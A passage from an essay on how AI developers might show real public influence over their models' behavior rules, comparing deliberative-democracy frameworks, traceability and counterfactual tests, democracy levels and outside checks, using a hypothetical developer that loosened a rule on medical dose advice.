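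Dryzek replies that a panel should contribute its arguments, rather than its conclusions, to public debate. Some panels' reports emphasize what the members decided, and others emphasize why. A citizen who reads the reasoning can reject it, and so doesn't have to defer. Lafont doubts that sharing arguments would draw many more people into deliberation when public debate is full of sound bites and manipulation. Dryzek's answer works well in Oregon, where voters can use the arguments at the ballot box, but less well for a company's panel, because no public vote follows.

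People can have good reasons to defer, as when they let a surgeon operate, and a defender of panels might say that such deference is harmless. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes political, reflective and informational blind deference. A developer can do a lot about missing information by publishing the panel's evidence and transcripts. But a patient could read and agree with all of it and still have no control when the company changes the rule.

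Lafont also compares panel members, whom supporters often call "citizen-representatives", with populist leaders who claim to embody the people. Both claims rest on resemblance, which, as Pitkin's map shows, is not the same as authority. A company that relies on a panel asks for even more trust, because the public must trust both the panel's members and the company's judgment about which of their recommendations to follow.

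### Publics that stay together

Farrell and Hahrie Han, another political scientist, think the debate about AI and democracy focuses too much on panels chosen by lot. They describe democratic politics as a struggle between people with different interests, who form parties, movements and associations and stay together long enough to bargain. People who expect to meet again have a reason to accept a compromise and keep to it.

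One example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to patients in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the early arguments but later had to include patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. It took them a decade to agree on a version that most of them could accept.

A lasting group can also notice what happens after a consultation ends. When the new chief executive in the earlier invented case deleted the kidney question, the weekend's participants had already gone home. An association of kidney patients would have been more likely to notice the change, and it would have had members to mobilize and perhaps a lawyer.

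But many people affected by AI have no such association. Job applicants rejected by a model don't know one another, and may not know that a model screened their letters. Selection by lot at least gives them a chance of a seat on a panel. A company can also choose to consult the friendliest association, or pay for a new one. The people arguing about kidneys were trying to change a national allocation scheme, whereas a developer could listen to a patients' group for ten years and then do as it liked. Farrell and Han allow panels a supporting role, which seems right, since panels can reach people whom organized groups miss.

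### Webs instead of systems

Mendonça and colleagues would give up the idea of a deliberative system. They think it encourages researchers to assign each institution a fixed function and then check whether arguments travel from one institution to the next. They propose studying "deliberative ecologies" instead, which are changing webs of people, institutions and objects that support and constrain one another.

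This approach is good at revealing two problems that a checklist could miss. One is that arguments change as they move, which is why Mendonça and colleagues speak of translation instead of transmission. A woman's complaint that a model's advice nearly killed her father might reach the people who write the rules as "occasional user concern about dosage". An analyst who checked only whether the topic had reached them would not notice the change.

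Adding forums can also weaken the public. In Brazil, discussions of mining licenses were spread over so many stages and venues that local people and environmentalists struggled to follow them or grasp a project's full impact. An AI developer with a survey, a panel, a feedback form and an advisory council could likewise leave its critics unsure where to object, and a careless systemic analyst could still count these as four channels of transmission.

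However, Mendonça and colleagues decline to judge the whole ecology, because they think no observer can see all of it. That makes the framework awkward for a company to exploit, since no company can claim that an ecology has approved its rules. But it also gives critics less to say when every web looks complicated. Mendonça and colleagues put people, institutions and technologies on the same footing, and treat what each can do as a result of its relations with the others. This may be good sociology, but it would help a company accused of laundering to describe its decision as the product of a web. They acknowledge that the approach needs case studies and more thought about webs that turn out to be undemocratic.

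### Deliberation as one job among several

Owen and Smith offer a second alternative to the systemic view, besides their proposal about citizens' deliberative stance. They suggest that theorists ask what role deliberation should play within a democratic system, instead of whether the whole system is deliberative. Like Warren, they treat deliberation as one practice among several, especially useful for communicating and forming a common will. Researchers would compare countries to learn where deliberation belongs, how to protect it there, and when citizens would do better to fight than to reason together.

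Under this approach, a critic can accept everything the company with the well-run panel says about the quality of the discussion and still ask what gave the company the right to decide, and how people can get rid of a rule they reject. More deliberation wouldn't answer either question, because this approach treats deliberation as separate from authorizing decisions or removing rules. A good panel therefore can't make up for a missing vote. Under the systemic view, strength in one place can sometimes make up for weakness in another, so a company has a reason to advertise its strengths.

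That makes Owen and Smith's second alternative the hardest of these frameworks to misuse. But it is only a sketch, written for countries that already have elections and courts. A developer could reply that parliament authorizes it and customers can remove it, so its panel only needs to give good advice. As before, this is a fair defense only if, in practice, parliament can step in and the people affected can leave.

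No framework is safe if the developer can withdraw from the arrangement whenever it likes. It could run the panel, meet the patients' association, study the whole web of relations and give deliberation a carefully limited role, then reverse the rule the following week. To prevent this, somebody outside the company needs the power to block or undo its decision. Without that power, a company could copy everything about Oregon's jury except the binding vote. The power wouldn't guarantee good rules, because a regulator or patients' group might use it badly, though deliberation could help them use it well.

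## What standard would separate real public influence from cover?

The hypothetical developer that loosened its rule on medical advice made the decision in January and gathered its evidence of public support in March. A useful standard would fail that developer and pass one that changed its rule because of what people told it. The standard would also have to keep working after developers learned about it and hired staff to meet it.

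Even proven public influence on a rule wouldn't give the company the right to impose it, so the standard also has to cover who could have stopped the decision.

### Tests of reasoning

Owen and Smith suggest that every part of a deliberative system should meet a "deliberative minimum", except where people are so disadvantaged that Fung's rule excuses them. They don't say exactly where the minimum lies, but they find an indication of it in the Manifesto, where Mansbridge and her co-authors wrote that to deliberate with someone is to understand that person as "a self-authoring source of reasons and claims". As a test, this means the people in each part of the system must treat those they deal with as having reasons that could change their own minds.

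The January decision fails the standard because the product team gave patients and pharmacists no chance to change its mind. The survey also fails because it counted preferences without collecting reasons.

But a courteous company can easily meet this minimum. Suppose the team had invited ten pharmacists, listened with real interest and then kept to its plan. It would have passed, because the minimum concerns how people treat one another, not whether objections ever change a decision. The minimum is also harder for critics to meet than for the company. Patients who shout outside the company's offices fall below it unless they can show that they are oppressed, while the staff inside have facilitators and good manners to help them meet it. Theorists could lower the minimum to allow shouting, but Owen and Smith point out that any idea of respect compatible with the Tea Party's rhetoric would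 probably be too thin to mean much.

A fair-minded discussion can leave people out without anyone noticing. In *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, Pottle argues that the concepts speakers bring to a debate can disproportionately reflect the outlook of advantaged groups, which impedes marginalized citizens even under the most favorable rules. For example, if the company's staff sort every complaint into "errors" and "preferences", a patient who felt pushed into trusting the model has no easy way to say so.

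In the 2008 article *Deliberative Democratic Theory and Empirical Political Science*, Thompson demands that every practice "at some point in time be deliberatively justified", in the words Owen and Smith quote. Dryzek adopted this demand as a safeguard. A developer that never defended its closed meetings to anyone would fail this standard.

However, "at some point" sets no deadline, so a developer can keep promising a review without ever holding one. The demand also applies to practices, not single decisions. People might deliberate and conclude that companies should write their own rules because they are thinking mostly of rules about tone and formatting. The January decision would then fall under a practice that people had justified, even though nobody had discussed doses.

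Alfred Moore's *Deliberative elitism?* (2016) suggests how to narrow this gap. It examines how a democracy should relate experts' discussions to other discussions and to the publics watching them, and it emphasizes deliberation about the division of labor itself. People outside the company would therefore discuss whether a product team should be settling questions about doses at all. Any permission they gave could also expire on a fixed date unless they renewed it. The company could still game this version by choosing the outsiders or by letting renewal become a formality.

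### Published reasons and a traceable record

A more direct test requires the developer to publish its reasons with each rule and answer every serious objection. Federal agencies in the United States work under a version of this test. Before most regulations take effect, an agency must publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the regulation if the agency ignored them. The March announcement would fail because it listed signs of support but didn't answer the doctor's question about the error rate.

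An agency's lawyers know that a judge may read their answers, but a developer would be judging its own. It could answer the weakest objections at length, or have an AI model write a polite reply to each of 10,000 comments overnight. The test also doesn't guarantee that the published reasons are the real ones. Staff who settled on a rule in January for commercial reasons could write a persuasive medical case for it in March. Patients would still gain something, since a pharmacist can check a medical argument whatever its motive, but they would learn nothing about whether they had influenced the rule.

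To show that public input influenced its rules, a developer must have a dated record that outsiders can follow from a particular contribution to a particular change in the text. The record must also show which contributions the developer rejected and why. Anthropic left a short record of this kind when it credited a principle on disability rights to its 2023 experiment. OpenAI left a longer one when it published its survey data and the proposals it had turned down.

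The medical example fails this test because a decision made in January can't have come from evidence gathered in March. But a company can pass it by adopting only the suggestions it already favored. Suppose each participant has a 1-in-200 chance of suggesting the change the company has planned. If 1,000 people take part, the probability that at least one suggests it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The company can then publish an accurate record linking a participant's suggestion to its plan. It can also hide its earlier decision by leaving the January meeting out of the minutes and opening the official file in March.

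### Participation that leaves a record and changes little

The best evidence about the limits of record-keeping comes from government. Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents on Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland, and found that official records lose the most challenging demands. They call this a "legibility trap". The political scientist James Scott used "legibility" to describe how states simplify social life into categories that officials can administer.

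Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. In its published FAQ, the county calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings held specifically for the project. According to a separate evaluation, the stakeholders were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families whose data the tool uses don't appear as participants in any of the documents. Other researchers had recorded affected families objecting that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children, but no official document shows the county considering that objection, even to reject it.

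In Detroit, the objection did reach the decision-makers. The police had signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organizer Tawana Petty testified that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council then voted to extend the contract, and one councilmember explained his vote by saying that crime victims want every available tool. Petty had questioned whether the system should exist, but the council weighed her testimony as one preference about public safety among others.

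Detroit passed an ordinance in 2021 that requires a hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. The ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's better results to four conditions. The law gave the public side the power to refuse, and did so before any consultation began. The body reviewing the police was legally independent of them, the city had to show that a technology's benefits outweighed its costs, and the review recurred every year. Even so, the reviewing commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission requested.

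The two researchers interpreted the documents themselves and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they don't report how often they had agreed. They say they would be refuted by a well-designed process that held a deployed public system to account with no legal authority behind it. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed, though they don't report a systematic search for one.

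The study is still strong evidence that a full record doesn't prove influence, since one documented counterexample is enough to show this. A company's records would probably be less reliable than Allegheny's, because public-records laws let outsiders compare a government's documents with one another. A traceability test for developers therefore needs a place to record demands to drop a rule entirely, and someone other than the developer has to check the record.

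### Counterfactual sensitivity

A developer that adopts only the suggestions it already favored has a real record of adopting public suggestions, but it would have made the same decision without them. Counterfactual sensitivity directly measures the debate's influence as the share of plausible debate outcomes, weighted by probability, that would have changed the decision. If p(d) is the probability of debate outcome d, and r(d) is the rule the developer would have adopted after it, sensitivity is the sum of p(d) over every outcome for which r(d) differs from the rule the developer actually adopted.

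The medical announcement cited four facts: opinion pieces, a survey of users, a rise in health questions and a rival's similar rule. Suppose each of these could have come out for or against the change, independently and with equal probability. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible outcomes. The result depends on how the developer would have responded:

| What the developer would have done | Outcomes that change the decision | Sensitivity |
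|---|---|---|
| Loosen the rule whatever happened | 0 of 16 | 0% |
| Keep the old rule if the survey and the opinion pieces both opposed the change | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| Do what the survey favored | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| Do what the rival did | 8 of 16 | 50% |

The company that decided in January belongs in the top row because the debate, however long or lively, had no influence on its decision.

The bottom two rows have the same score, but only one of those developers was listening to anything like the public. The measure therefore has to exclude outcomes that aren't about the public's views or reasons. The four facts also include hardly any arguments. A better list would include whether pharmacists showed that the model overlooks kidney problems, since a developer should respond to that even if most users liked the new rule.

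The equal probabilities are convenient but unrealistic. A survey that reaches only current users may be 90% likely to support whatever brings them more features. A developer that sincerely promised to obey that survey would have a sensitivity of 10% rather than 50%. A company can just as easily inflate its measured sensitivity by filling its list with dramatic outcomes that will never happen and announcing that it would have yielded to all of them.

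The greatest difficulty is that nobody observes r(d) for debates that never took place. The developer can partly solve this by committing beforehand, for example by announcing that it will keep the old rule if more than one answer in 5,000 contains a dangerous dose. Outsiders can also check whether past consultations changed its plans. If a company has held 20 consultations and kept its original plan every time, the plans may all have been good, but the company would need to explain why it never learned anything from the public. An auditor could also give separate groups of staff different summaries of a debate and see whether their decisions differ. This would work only if the staff didn't know which summary was real, which is hard to arrange when the debate is in the newspapers.

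A low score is not misconduct in itself. It counts against a developer only when the developer claims that the public influenced it.

### The power to contest and to refuse

Influence can end whenever the developer loses interest, as happened in the invented case where a new chief executive deleted the question about kidneys. Whether other people had power depends on what they could have done about the deletion.

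Moore argues in *Critical Elitism* that experts' authority depends on the public's judgment, exercised where there are "live possibilities for protest, opposition and scrutiny". Global Policy's *Book Review* explains that, in this account, experts keep justifying themselves over time, and citizens may reject one of their decisions while still accepting their role. By Moore's test, an expert body has authority only as long as people can really contest its conclusions and withdraw their support.

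A developer that threatened its critics or hid its error rates would fail this test. By the same test, pharmacists' silence is some evidence that they accept the rule if they knew the error rate and could easily have objected, but not if they never saw the error rate.

But Moore was writing about experts such as climate scientists, who have little power over people who stop believing them. A developer makes rules, so withdrawing support from it may change nothing. Even if every pharmacist in the country stops trusting the developer, its model will go on suggesting doses. A company could therefore pass the test by operating in a country with a free press, and could point to an open feedback form as further proof.

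*When is Deliberation Democratic?* holds that people need powers such as voting, petitioning and contesting, and that these powers are democratic only if the people affected by a decision can actually use them, on equal and equitable terms. By this standard, a feedback form in English would fail a patient who reads only Spanish.

Owen and Smith propose such a power, a qualified veto, but they designed it only for people who would lose from a less equal distribution of deliberative capacity, and they don't say what would qualify it. Extending the veto to behavior rules goes beyond their proposal, but the same reasoning applies if a rule leaves some people less able to speak for themselves or exposes them to harm for other people's benefit. Kidney patients, for example, might be able to suspend the new rule on doses until an independent medical panel had reviewed it.

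With that veto in place, the January decision could not have taken effect over the patients' objection. A harmful rule could still take effect if the people it harmed had no veto, or if the company bought the veto-holders' agreement. The developer could also give the veto to a friendly patients' group, or attach a condition that nobody can meet, as Facebook did with its turnout threshold.

A veto is of little use to people who can't find one another or don't know what is happening. Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor, of Queensland University of Technology, deal with this problem in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. They argue that affected people can contest a company's decisions only if three requirements are met:

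1. People can organize. Most existing appeals handle one person's complaint about one output, so they seldom reach the rule behind it.
2. Power is divided among several bodies that check one another, inside and outside the company.
3. People have sources of information that the company doesn't control.

Their model divides power among "semi-autonomous" actors, each independent enough to object but also open to scrutiny. In their example, a drug company's chief executive has to sign personally if a production manager overrules a bad report from quality control. An AI developer could give a medical safety officer the same standing. The officer would need protection from dismissal, since companies have often dissolved or bypassed the boards meant to check them. In 2022, members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned because the company hadn't consulted them about a plan for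 armed drones in schools.

A formal division of power can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but staff and investors forced it to take him back within days. Cohen and Suzor point out that the board never gave clear and persuasive reasons, which made its decision look arbitrary. If the board had been required to explain itself, it might have kept more support.

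As sources of information, they recommend auditors who don't sell the company other services, public databases of incidents, and something like freedom-of-information requests. With these, the doctor in the medical example could have compared the company's error rate with reports from pharmacies.

Together, the three requirements would make the January decision much harder to hide. The company could still refuse to reverse it, even after listening to well-organized, well-informed critics. Cohen and Suzor rely partly on dialogue and shaming to make companies respond. A developer could also game the requirements by funding a friendly patients' group, appointing a weak safety officer or releasing so much data that nobody can find the error rate.

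### How much power has the developer handed over?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a quick way to compare developers' arrangements, which none of these tests provides. Its Democracy Levels framework, modeled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, rates how far a "unilateral authority", such as a company, has transferred its power over one kind of decision to a democratic process. A process counts as democratic if its participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage.

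| Level | What the company has handed over | The rule on doses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Staff write the rule |
| L1 | Advice: the company starts a process when it likes, sets the question and interprets the result | A panel makes recommendations |
| L2 | Drafting: the company carries out the result unless it amends or vetoes it under criteria fixed in advance | A panel writes the rule, and staff can veto it on grounds they published earlier |
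| L3 | The decision: the result binds the company if it is feasible and within the question set | The panel's rule takes effect |
| L4 | The timing: a binding process starts automatically when a stated condition is met | Any plan to let the model suggest doses triggers a panel |
| L5 | The process itself: a system of checks and balances decides when and how such processes run | Outside bodies decide when panels meet and how they work |

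The hypothetical developer was at L0, since its survey came too late to inform anything. Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 experiment as arguably a move from L0 to L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set in advance its criteria for editing and accepting the public's statements, and L3 if Anthropic had made a binding commitment to adopt the result. They also put Meta's Community Forums at L1. Meta's Oversight Board, a body that reviews its moderation decisions, is at L4 when it rules on individual posts but only at L1 when it advises on policy.

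The levels are useful for exposing inflated claims. A company that consulted a panel at L1 can't honestly describe the result as the public's decision. But the levels measure only how much power a company transfers, and it could give a binding vote to a badly informed or unrepresentative group. The Oversight Board, for example, has real power over posts but wasn't designed to represent the public.

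Ovadya and colleagues therefore add 13 "dimensions" of quality. Some concern the process, such as whether participants are representative and informed. Others concern the company, including its "ability to bind" itself technically and legally. The rest concern outside conditions, such as whether the public knows about the process and whether watchdogs can hold the company to its promises. One dimension, "legibility", means that outsiders can understand and verify what the company did. In the study of public agencies, the word meant almost the opposite, that officials made the public easy to process. A company can achieve both kinds of legibility by publishing a clear report of only the objections that fitted its form.

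L3 is the easiest level to game because the company still decides when to hold a process and what to ask. It could let a panel make binding decisions about how the model words its advice but never ask the panel about doses. L4 removes some of this control, but the company can still choose the condition that starts the process. Facebook's old voting system appeared to meet L4, since enough comments triggered a vote that could bind the company. Its weakness would appear under the "robustness" dimension, which includes what happens when turnout is low.

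### The outside checks of 2026

Some outsiders now have access to AI developers that few would have expected when most of these tests appeared. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

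METR has already used its right to publish to criticize a developer. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. An evaluator that needed Anthropic's approval to publish might have found that harder to say.

Embedded evaluators can embarrass a developer. The European Union sees less of a company's daily work than they do, but it has more power. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

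| | Embedded evaluators | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Agreement with the developer | Law |
| Main subject | Safety and risk | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Strongest sanction | A critical report | Fines and limits on sale |
| Power to approve behavior rules for the public | None | None |

These checks apply to a behavior rule when it could cause serious harm, as a rule that allowed dangerous advice about doses might. They are much less likely to apply to a rule about which side of a political dispute the model presents as settled. A model can be safe and lawful under many different sets of rules, and neither check is meant to establish which set the public would choose.

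Embedded evaluators could still solve a problem common to every test of influence. Outsiders who never see the January meeting can't tell a laundered announcement from an honest one, but an examiner with an employee's access might. The examiner's assignment would have to expand to cover how the company makes its rules as well as how its models behave. It would also help if the company couldn't end the examiner's access over unwelcome findings, since an evaluator who depends on the company's agreement has a reason to soften criticism.

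### The smallest set that blocks the example

A dated record is enough to expose the original medical announcement. But a developer that knew about the test would simply delay its formal decision until April, so the standard has to block that version too. Three requirements seem to be enough:

1. **A commitment in advance.** Before consulting anyone, the developer publishes the change it favors, its reasons, including commercial ones, and the findings that would make it drop the change. Someone outside the company confirms that those findings could plausibly occur.
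2. **A record that an outsider checks.** The developer records what it did with each contribution, including demands to abandon the change. An examiner with access to internal files reports publicly on whether the record is true.
3. **A power to suspend.** A body that represents affected people, and that the developer doesn't appoint, can suspend the rule. The developer can restore it only by persuading a third party that it doesn't control.

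Each requirement prevents a failure that the other two would allow. Without the commitment, the developer could consult people, record every objection, reject them all and announce that the rule followed a broad consultation. Without the examiner, it could publish a list of conditions and then misreport whether the evidence met them. A developer that satisfied both would have shown that the public had real influence, but without the power to suspend, a new chief executive could undo the result the following year.

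A developer that makes no claim about the public doesn't need the first two. The third would still apply wherever a rule seriously affects people who can't avoid it, because their complaint is about the company's power rather than its honesty. The deliberative minimum isn't on the list because a polite company can meet it without changing anything. Still, the people who use these powers would use them better if they reasoned well together.

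Meeting the full set of requirements takes a lot of time. Cohen and Suzor accept that dividing power slows decisions down, and AI companies value speed. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes don't have to be slow if people invest in better ones, which is reasonable but largely a prediction. A developer can save more time by applying the requirements to fewer rules. Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest case for sharing power where a decision affects third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the trouble. By those criteria, the requirements would apply to a rule about doses but not to one about how often the model uses exclamation marks.

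Emergencies need an exception. If the model starts recommending lethal doses, the company should tighten the rule the same day and explain its decision later. Detroit's ordinance shows the danger of letting the powerful party define an emergency, so the outside body should write the definition. Any emergency rule should expire after a few weeks unless that body renews it.

The second difficulty is expertise. Somebody has to judge whether one dangerous answer in 5,000 is a plausible and sensible threshold, and Oakland's nine volunteers show what happens when reviewers have legal powers but no staff. The reviewers would need paid specialists, perhaps funded by a levy so that the company pays but doesn't choose them. Some material also has to stay confidential, such as private health conversations or details that would help people misuse the model. The "true opacity" that Buhmann and Fieseler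 describe is harder to address. If even the developers can't predict a rule's effects, a perfect record of how the rule came about reveals little about those effects, and the body with the power to suspend the rule would need evidence from after the release.

The harm to minorities is the hardest to reduce. A developer can become more sensitive to the public by becoming more sensitive to the majority, and most users might accept a rule that endangers the few with failing kidneys. Cohen and Suzor note that cleverer voting methods don't remove this danger. Under quadratic voting, for example, people can give more weight to the issues they care about most, but a majority that strongly opposes equal treatment can still win. The advance commitment's conditions should therefore include harm to small groups, and some protections should not depend on public opinion.

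The power to suspend helps a minority that holds it, but it favors the existing rule. Kidney patients could use it to stop the model from suggesting doses. Another minority, people who have no doctor, might need that advice and would go without it for as long as the suspension lasted.
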